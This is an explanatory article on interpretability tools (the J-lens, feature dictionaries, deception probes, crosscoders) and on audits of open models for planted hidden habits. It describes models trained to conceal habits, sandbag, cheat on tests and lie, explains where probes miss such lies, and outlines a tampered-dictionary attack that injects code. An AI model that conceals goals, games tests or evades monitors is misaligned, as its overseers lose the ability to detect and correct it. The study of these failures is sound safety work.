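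Each model needs its own lens, which anyone with the model's weights can compute, or "fit". Neuronpedia soon offered lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It also asked for contributions, especially lenses for larger models and other model families. Individuals have since published many more.

### How the lens works

Suppose someone slightly changes an activation in the middle of a model. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation, both at that token and at later ones. The J-lens uses the average size and direction of this effect:

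J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_t is the activation at the chosen layer for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation for the same or a later token. The average E runs over tokens and over many prompts. J is a square table of numbers, with one row and one column for each number in the activation. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by J and then applies the model's own last step:

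lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The logit lens is the same formula without J.

A toy model shows the difference. Its activations have two numbers, and its vocabulary has two words. The first number of the final activation is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "table". Raising the second number of a mid-layer activation by 0.01 changes the final activation by (0.010, 0.000) on one prompt and (0.008, 0.004) on another. The average is (0.009, 0.002). Dividing by 0.01 gives the second column of J, (0.9, 0.2). Suppose the same procedure for the first number gives (0.1, 0.4). For the activation h = (1, 2),

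J h = (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2, 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = (1.9, 0.8).

Without the rescaling, the J-lens gives "spider" a probability of 75%. The logit lens uses (1, 2) directly and gives "table" 73%. At this layer, the toy model represents its tendency to say "spider" mainly in the second number, which the logit lens counts toward "table".

Averaging over prompts matters because the effect on a single prompt depends on how the model is using a concept there. Counting later tokens matters because a model can look up a concept before it needs the word. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and looks up "basketball" well before using it. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token did only slightly better than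 the logit lens.

Training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the model's output, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip to the answer. On a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, whereas the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". (They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth.)

Their best-known example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, Claude has to identify the animal as a spider. At the middle layers the J-lens displays "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the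 smaller Haiku 4.5. Neuronpedia gave a Qwen model nearly the same question, and "spiders" ranked first in the list.

The lens can only display single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It also doesn't show how the words relate, so a reader who sees "manager", "bribe" and "inspector" in a list can't tell who bribed whom. In roughly the first third of a model, the lists are mostly noise.

The lens's output depends on the model's vocabulary, which led to a new finding with one of the copies. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a lens for Qwen3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. The lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" after ambiguous text, such as a line that might or might not be from a poem. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls the result preliminary because steering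 may simply have damaged the model.

### What fitting costs

The standard method needs, for each prompt, one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to trace effects back through a model) for every number in the activation. Each pass covers all the layers. Qwen3.6 27B has 5,120 numbers per activation, so 25 prompts take 128,000 passes and 1,000 prompts take 5.12 million. The code runs many of these passes together.

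Anthropic fitted its lenses on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, but for Sonnet 4.5, 10 prompts were already enough to beat the older lenses. *Anthropic's J-Lens: a research engineer's analysis* reports that fitting a lens for GPT-2 Medium on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one modest data-centre graphics card. A tutorial called *The Jacobian lens* also used 100 prompts, for the newer but still small Qwen3.5 0.8B, and the fit took about 11 hours on a laptop. Nanda and his colleagues fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts in about an hour, using eight powerful graphics cards, but did little to check the result. Their fit still took far less computing than Anthropic's larger Gemma NLA, which covers only a single layer.

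### Comparing the copies

Neuronpedia's released lenses use 1,000 prompts, according to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, which suggests about 100 for a first attempt and supplies a script for fitting and publishing new lenses. solarkyle, in *jspace lenses*, used 75 to 100 prompts for each of five models. Blank's collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers eight models with 25 prompts each. The largest of these models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has about 280 billion parameters. The collection also pairs each J-lens with an R-lens, a variant that changes how the backward pass treats certain parts of the model and gives cleaner lists at early layers.

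In the GPT-2 Medium fit, the error fell with the square root of the number of prompts, so using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 would make it only about three times smaller. The same analysis found about four times as much error at layer 4 as at layer 20, which implies that layer 4 needs 16 times as many prompts for the same precision. The choice of text seems to matter little. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) built a score on the J-lens and refitted the lens on different text, and the rankings barely changed (correlations of 0.964 to 0.990). For the middle layers, a careful fit on 100 prompts is probably good enough for most purposes.

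Prompt counts can also mislead. *jspace-lenses*, a separate project with a similar name, fitted Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 prompts but estimated J from 32 random directions per prompt instead of computing all 4,096 rows. If each direction takes one pass, that is 32,000 passes, fewer than a third of the number needed for an exact fit on 25 prompts.

A user also needs to know which version of the model a lens was made for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that J depends on every layer after the one it reads, so retraining any of those layers changes the correct lens. A model's name may not be enough to identify the version, because developers can replace the files behind it. solarkyle gives the exact revision code for all five models, so users can download the same weights.

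Some researchers deliberately use one lens for several versions of a model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a lens to the original Qwen3 8B on 24 texts and read every altered version through it. Differences in the word lists then can't come from refitting the lens, but they could mean either that the activations changed or that the lens no longer fits the later layers.

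Makers also differ in how they test their lenses. The maker of *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* used a prompt with a known answer, "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The lens correctly showed "Italy" at several middle layers and "euros" at layer 27. However, the maker ran this test on a pilot lens made from 100 prompts and did not repeat it on the 1,000-prompt lens they uploaded. The most thorough tests are in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which covers 24 stages of an Allen AI model's training.

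| Collection | Models | Prompts per lens | Exact model version given | Convergence check on the card | Other test on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solarkyle | 5 | 75–100 | Yes | No | Trivia questions, used for a classifier |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | 8 | 25 | Model names only; fitting settings stored in each file | No | None |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | 1 | 1,000 | Model name only | No | Known answer, on the pilot only |
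| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | 1, at 24 stages | 25 | Yes | Yes, two separate fits compared | Match with another maker's lens |

Neuronpedia publishes convergence files and fitting settings with its lenses, according to the card for *olmo-3-7b-jlens*. That project's maker has so far uploaded only a plan to do the same for later versions of Olmo 3, add a known-answer test, and say which layers users can trust.

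### Checking a lens by fitting it again

In the Olmo project, the lens's maker made four wrong attempts before getting the conventions right. One error was to record the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. Others concerned the layer at which to measure the effect, the treatment of the last token, and the order of averaging. Every version produced plausible numbers. The layer error gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a correct lens, so the difference could be mistaken for ordinary noise.

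The maker found the mistakes only by trying to reproduce Blank's lens for Qwen3.5 4B. Blank's file included the settings, so the maker could use the same number of prompts from the same collection, and the corrected code produced a lens with a similarity of 0.9984 to the published one. To measure how much two correct lenses can differ by chance, the maker fitted the same Olmo model on two separate sets of 25 prompts, which gave a similarity of 0.9870. Lenses from before and after a further 1,814 steps of late training had a similarity of 0.9735, so even a modest update to a model changes its lens by more than chance.

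These comparisons need some care. Much of any activation passes straight through the residual stream to the end, so J always contains something close to a plain copy of its input. As a result, the lens for an untrained Olmo with random weights had a similarity of 0.509 with the lens for the finished model. The maker therefore recommends subtracting the copied part first. For a test direction v, one compares

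Jᵀv − v

instead of Jᵀv. The similarity between the untrained and finished models then falls to 0.008.

Every entry in J has a fixed definition, so if two people use the same model and conventions and their lenses differ by more than noise, at least one of them has made an error. Nobody can check a dictionary this directly, because two dictionaries for the same model may contain different features without either maker having made a mistake. An auditor who doubts a downloaded lens can check it by refitting it on 25 prompts, provided the maker has recorded the settings. These vary between makers. Blank measures the effect at the second-to-last layer and skips the first four tokens of each prompt, whereas the maker of the Qwen3 8B lens measures it at the last layer and skips 16.

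### A correct lens can still be a poor one

Refitting shows that J was computed correctly, but not that the resulting words reveal what the model is doing. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* makes the sharpest criticism. Its author checked the code against direct changes to the model and found almost no error. But the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium.

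Gurnee and colleagues had already found in Anthropic's paper that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. They regard this as a strength because they want it to show intermediate steps. That explanation doesn't cover the replication's second test, on tokens up to five places ahead, where the J-lens should do well but lost again. However, the replication's author tested no model above 355 million parameters and acknowledges that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

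The research engineer also found that the J-lens did worse on GPT-2 Medium, and traced the problem to a few directions in J that give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. The suggested fix is to replace J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged, and λ is a number the user chooses. Some improvement was inevitable, because a large enough λ makes J negligible and leaves the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 on next-token agreement, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens, so J was contributing something.

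On a larger model, the J-lens had a small advantage over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for cases in which the Italian model Minerva 7B had the true answer among its top ten internal words but did not output it. The J-lens found 25 and the logit lens 21. In the four extra cases, the answer ranked eighth or ninth with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so the margin depends on the choice of cutoff.

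Nanda raised a different doubt about the swapping experiments. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, in which case replacing "France" would change the answer directly, with no intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues ran further experiments to test this. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the intermediate concept before the answer. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude, but the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen3.6 27B.

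He is less persuaded by experiments in which Anthropic removed words such as "fake" from Claude's activations and Claude then behaved worse in a safety test. Removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes affects what it does next. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring, and they accept that it could miss a well-practised bad habit or a plan with no single-word name.

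The paper's comparison with human consciousness also attracted attention. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote commentaries at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, note that Gurnee and colleagues were still revising the paper while corresponding with them, partly in response to their queries. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and an auditor can use the lens without settling that question.

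### Two attempts to use a lens as a detector

solarkyle used the lenses to build a classifier that estimates the risk of a wrong answer, so that an application can pass risky questions on. It is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a linear probe, but its inputs are ten measurements taken from the lens's output instead of the raw activation. A second version adds four more inputs. solarkyle trained the classifier on Gemma 4 E4B and then applied it to the other Gemma models in the set without retraining. It scored between 0.74 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would therefore rate the wrong one as riskier about three times in four.

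That is useful if it holds up, but the evidence comes from only three other Gemma models, one of which is a modified copy of another. The user must also rescale the measurements for each new model, which requires a sample of questions but not their correct answers. The card gives no transfer score for Qwen. It also omits how well the model's ordinary confidence in its answer predicts mistakes, although solarkyle published the data needed for that comparison.

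A commenter on Nanda's review compared a lens with a simpler method, having set the standard for success in advance. The commenter used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5 7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690, a gap too small to meet the standard. On control questions with no hint, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter treats this as chance, although the reported range of 0.532 to 0.659 lies just above 0.5. Nanda had expected more false alarms, but the test provides little evidence that the lens would show an auditor much that a careful reader of the transcript would miss.

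## Independent audits of open models with published tools

A lens or dictionary can pass every check and still not help an auditor learn anything about the model that a good interviewer would miss. In the comparisons published so far, auditors have seldom learned such things from these tools. Those who prompted a model in unusual ways mostly found as much as those who read its activations, and sometimes more. The tools have been most useful for suggesting what to ask about and for explaining behaviour that people had already noticed.

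### Planted habits

The cleanest test of an auditing method is to train a bad habit into an open model and see whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits. Some habits, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

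The team, most of whom were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, taught each of the 14 habits either with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing a model that has the habit. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of keeping quiet or with a stricter method that also penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if a second AI model judged any of them correct. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. The tools that use activations were Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which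 are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses activations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with the opening words already filled in | No | 51.6% |
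| Summaries of conversations held by an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of the role in which it learned to hide its habit. For example, when it continues raw text, it is no longer answering as an assistant. Anyone running open weights can have it do this without an interpretability tool.

The tools that use activations helped most with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. Average success on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stricter training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Goodfire's dictionary and the logit lens gave little benefit on any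 type of model.

The dictionary clearly helped in one case, where a model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. Features about AI governance and criticism of government were active, so the agent asked about AI policy and found that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to illustrate what a tool can do, and the agent found the same habit in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools.

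The agent also missed good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The dictionary gave the agent a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent, because they confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent spent time investigating them. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using such tools.

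A later method, the introspection adapter, did better by changing the model itself. It adds a small set of weights that trains the model to report what it has learned to do. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a success rate of 59% on the same 56 models, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses internals. Since *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for raw text continuation, the advantage over prompting may be very small.

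### How far planted habits can be trusted

An audit that fails to find a hidden habit means little if the model never had it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models that the *AuditBench* team had made from Qwen3 14B. Only seven passed its test, which required a model to show its habit in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. The main *AuditBench* results come from models made from Llama, which showed their habits more often than the original Llama did.

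Establishing that a model knows about its habit is even harder. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive or conceal, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said (*Did you lie?*). A model trained to deny a habit may have learned to do so without knowing that it has the habit. In that case, a lie detector that does not flag the denial is correct, although the test counts it as a failure.

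Knowing the answer in advance can also make a tool look better than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of auditors examined ten models without knowing which were deliberately underperforming. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditors could not identify those models from their answers alone. Once the auditors knew which models were underperforming, they could look for methods that would have caught them, but according to the paper, this kind of success is not strong evidence that the same methods would have worked blind.

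A tool works best when a model's secret is in a form the tool can show. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a word without ever saying it. While one of them gave hints about "smile", the logit lens showed that word's probability peaking at around layers 30 to 37. The lens is less suited to revealing a hidden attitude to regulation, because no single word expresses it.

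In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses from open models to see whether the tools help with behaviour that nobody planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B was given a program with a function called randomNum(max, min) and answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs to a and b, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong, so the original names had misled the model.

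The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. Opus could use a dictionary, an activation oracle or an NLA to read the model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma or for Qwen3 8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after a night of automatic adjustments to the prompts and settings.

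All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour, as the NLA did in Anthropic's test with the hidden motive. Here their output usually mentioned both the detail that the change targeted and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The NLA's text explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that really mattered. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow steering because it was too close to running the experiment. Auditors have no such restriction, and a complete investigation by changing prompts cost about $1 to $2. The study therefore gives auditors little reason to use these tools to explain behaviour they can already reproduce. It doesn't test whether the tools can reveal behaviour that nobody has noticed.

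### Censorship in Chinese models

Models from Chinese developers are a natural test for methods of eliciting hidden knowledge, because they often give false answers about politics despite having the correct information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compared the answers of two Qwen3 models with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored OpenAI model. The Qwen models usually gave false or evasive answers but occasionally gave true ones, which shows that they had the information.

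Prompting worked well here too. One of the best methods had the model continue a raw text in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" then replies. Another put 16 truthful answers on other subjects before the question. Both methods also worked on DeepSeek R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. Retraining was even more effective on the smaller Qwen3 model. Ten attempts at each question yielded 26% of the facts before the model was trained on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and 73% afterward. None of the methods removed false answers completely.

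Casademunt and colleagues also tried a dictionary. They kept Chinese topics out of the feature labels so that the dictionary couldn't act as a keyword search. A few features seemed to reveal something extra, but most were tied to the words that activated them. The researchers found no evidence that the dictionary was effective at bringing out the hidden facts.

Probes did better. The team trained them on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the model makes the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. None of the pairs concerned China, but the probes could still detect false answers about Chinese politics. However, when the researchers showed the censored model its own answer and said that another model had written it, the censored model judged the answer almost as well as an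 uncensored model would. This method was more accurate than the probe for the larger Qwen model and about as accurate for the smaller one, though the probe required less computation.

A probe that detects a political subject may reveal little about how a model handles it. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One repeated propaganda, one gave the facts, one made things up and one changed the subject. Linear probes identified the question as politically sensitive with perfect accuracy at every layer of all four models, so they could not show how the responses would differ. The probes also separated food from technology perfectly, since a probe has thousands of weights and can separate almost any two subjects when there are few examples.

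Auditors can measure how much a model censors without access to its activations. CAISI reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to those of DeepSeek R1. Activations are useful for finding where in the model the censorship occurs and whether someone can turn it off.

### Looking for differences between two models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, approached the problem from the other direction, by looking for features that one model has and another lacks. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Their version divides the features into a shared list z_S and a private list for each model, z_A and z_B:

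ĥ_A = D_A(z_A, z_S) and ĥ_B = D_B(z_B, z_S).

One model's private features cannot help rebuild the other model's activations, so training does not push these features to be general. The auditor then reads their labels and tests the interesting features by steering.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B and found a Qwen-only feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a feature for claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

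Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but their comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model revealed something they had not known about: a feature, found only in gpt-oss-20b, that controlled whether the model refused requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted text but mostly made it up. Anyone could have found the refusals by asking for the right song lyrics, but they would have had to think of trying that. This is probably the best published example of a tool helping an audit of a real model.

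Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the features the method marks as private don't reflect any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depend on the random starting point. In three runs with different starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the more specific Chinese ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two. A model can also have a concept without having a private feature for it. Llama contains information about the Communist Party but has no matching direction that affects its answers in the same way.

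### Persona features

A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI used a dictionary to look for the cause in GPT-4o and found a feature for a "misaligned persona". Outsiders could not check this finding because GPT-4o's weights are closed.

Arditi (2025), in *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*, looked for the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, while in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The first step was to train a copy of each model on bad medical advice, which made it misbehave more generally. For each layer, one then takes the average activation just before the answer begins, in the original model and in the copy, and subtracts:

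δ = average(h_copy) − average(h_original).

The next step is to measure the cosine similarity between δ and each of the 131,072 feature directions in a dictionary. The 200 most similar features are those the bad training strengthened most. Llama's 200 included a feature that activates on jailbreak prompts asking the model to play an evil character. Strengthening it made Llama talk about causing widespread destruction. Qwen's included features for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains.

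Switching off ten such features at a single layer made the retrained models misbehave much less often, though they still misbehaved sometimes, and they continued to write coherently. This is better evidence than steering alone because it shows that the bad behaviour partly depended on the features. Surprisingly, many of the same features also became stronger in a copy trained on good medical advice, though less so. An auditor who saw only that an "evil persona" feature had become stronger after an update could therefore wrongly conclude that a harmless model was dangerous.

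Neuronpedia has hosted the dictionaries since September 2025, including Arditi's Qwen dictionary for layer 11, so anyone can look up the features and steer with them in a browser. This lets outsiders test OpenAI's explanation on models they can inspect, even though they can't repeat the original experiment. The method is limited as an audit because it requires the model from both before and after the bad training. In this case a few ordinary questions would also have revealed the misbehaviour, though the features helped to explain it.

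The training text mattered too. Dictionaries trained only on general text revealed substantially fewer features related to misalignment than those trained partly on chats.

### Probes for lies and invented facts

The best-known deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B came from Apollo Research in 2025. To train it, the researchers gave the model statements of fact, under an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and recorded the activations. When the probe examines an answer, it averages its score over the tokens:

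s = (1/n) Σ (w·h_t + b),

where h_t is the activation at token t and n is the number of tokens. If s exceeds a threshold, the probe reports a lie. Apollo reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a threshold meant to give false alarms on only 1% of ordinary ones.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found a mistake in Apollo's published code. It set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of the average score of each answer. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. They could find the mistake only because Apollo had published the code.

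A false alarm rate of 1% can also produce more false alarms than caught lies when lies are rare. If a model gives 10,000 honest answers and tells 100 lies, the corrected probe flags about 73 of the lies and about 100 of the honest answers. An auditor would have to read all 173 flagged answers to find the lies.

Many studies report only the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUC can still miss many lies when false alarms must be rare. Its researchers ran records of Google's Gemini models at work through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsified results had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. At the 2% rate, a task of 20 neutral turns would set off at least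 one false alarm about a third of the time, if the turns were independent.

Probes for invented details have a more modest aim and may be easier to use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to mark, word by word, the names and other specific items that a model makes up. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a more compute-intensive method that has the model answer several times and measures how much the meaning varies. The probes also detected some wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training data contained no mathematics. Readers can check a name or a date, so a false alarm does little harm here and is much easier to clear up than a false accusation of deceit.

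Deception probes have transferred less well. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to keep a secret and deny it, and discarded any of their answers in which the written reasoning gave no clear sign that the model knew the secret. They measured balanced accuracy,

(share of lies caught + share of honest answers cleared) / 2,

where 0.5 is chance. For Apollo's type of probe, the median fell from 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie to 0.52 when the models had learned to lie in training. A probe that falsely accused 1% of honest answers would get 0.52 if it caught just 5% of the lies. The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still partly rank the answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer suited them. A probe trained on the model's reply to "did you lie in the last message?" did somewhat better, at 0.65. An AI judge that read the model's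 reasoning scored 0.82, with an unfair advantage, since the researchers had kept only answers whose reasoning gave the secret away.

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results on some of the same models. The team trained probes that took several layers and many tokens as input at once, using about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. To score an answer, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models with a hidden goal, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others.

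The eighth model, trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, had an AUC of only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that, when asked, the model may not have believed it had this goal. When they put an example of its bad mathematics into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, but an auditor should be wary of it, because almost any missed lie can be excused by saying the model didn't believe it was lying.

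The team also measured how strongly the model favoured "No" when asked whether it had told the truth, which requires only its next-word probabilities. This method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so the probe gave no clear advantage in detecting hidden goals. Probes were more useful for catching sabotage by AI agents. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of a Qwen agent's bad steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript.

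On political falsehoods, all the probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers used only answers that were clearly true or clearly false, which makes the task easier. They justify using a probe by assuming that a Chinese model used as a monitor would not flag such falsehoods, but Casademunt and colleagues had found that Qwen flags them quite well if they appear to come from another model.

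One of their experiments showed that a probe can give a clean result even when a model is lying. They trained a model to steer business customers, but not free users, towards renting computers from a fictional company called Bird Labs. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest answers. When a free user asked, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials. The model seemed to have two personas, only one of which treated the goal as its own.

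Deception may correspond to more than one direction in a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deception, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process until new probes could no longer detect deception. They found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. In the smallest models they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, probes did no better than chance.

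*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a failed attempt to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game where it gained by hiding its role. The researchers used Goodfire's dashboard to turn features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down, and then all the way up. Llama lied about its role either way. The labels may have been wrong, or the lying may have relied on directions that the features did not cover.

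### What an audit can conclude

An active feature gives the auditor a reason to investigate. Its label may be wrong, as with the "reasoning" features that a stray "wait" could activate. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the model believes the idea, is acting on it or is only reading about it. In the AI regulation case, the evidence was the model's statements about AI laws, which anyone can check without a feature dictionary. If the auditor can't find matching behaviour, the auditor should report only that the feature was active.

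For a probe, the auditor can work out how much an alarm is worth. If it catches a share r of lies and falsely accuses a share f of honest answers, then

odds after an alarm = odds before × r / f,

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an answer is a lie. In the corrected Apollo figures, the probe flags 73.2% of lies (r = 0.732) and 1% of honest answers (f = 0.01), so an alarm raises the auditor's estimate to 89% and no alarm lowers it to 3%. If the probe catches only 5% of lies of this kind, with the same f, an alarm raises the estimate to 36% and no alarm leaves it at nearly 10%. For the free users of the Bird Labs model, r and f were both 2%, so neither result would change the estimate. The rates have to come from cases like the one under investigation, and nobody has them for a model that has learned to deceive in some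 unknown way.

An inactive dictionary feature is even weaker evidence that a behaviour is absent, because makers rarely publish r or f for individual features. The dictionary may lack the relevant direction, its maker may have removed that direction, or the model may use it only at another layer or with another kind of user. An auditor can report that a feature stayed inactive on a specific set of prompts. Before claiming more, they should introduce the behaviour into a copy of the model and show that the feature detects it there.

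If steering changes the model's behaviour, the direction can influence that behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, or that a confession produced this way is true, since steering towards honesty made the *AuditBench* models admit to things they had not done. The evidence that the model normally uses the direction is stronger if a random direction of the same strength doesn't have the same effect, if the feature is active when the behaviour occurs naturally, and if switching it off makes the behaviour rarer, as it did with the persona features. If steering changes nothing, this direction was not enough at this layer and strength, and the model may still be lying through a different mechanism.

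## A tampered dictionary, and who answers for a faulty tool

A tool that someone has altered on purpose can also mislead an auditor. In October 2026, Ahlers and colleagues at Humboldt University in Berlin published an experiment in which an altered dictionary controlled part of what a language model wrote, although nobody had changed the model itself. It is unclear who would have to pay for damage caused by such a dictionary, or by an unaltered tool that is faulty.

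### The altered dictionaries

The attacker in this experiment acts only once, by publishing a doctored copy of a dictionary. After that, the attacker has no access to the victim's computer, prompts or model. The victim downloads the copy and inserts it into the running model, as in the coding test described earlier.

The team altered only the decoder. For any given activation h,

z = E(h) as before, but ĥ = D′(z) instead of D(z),

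where D′ is the altered decoder. A user who looks up the active features for h sees the same list as with the original dictionary. But the activation that goes back into the model is different, and the difference makes the model add the line print("Hello World") to the programs it writes. The team chose this line because it is harmless and easy to count. A real attacker would presumably prefer a security hole, but the team did not test whether that would work as well.

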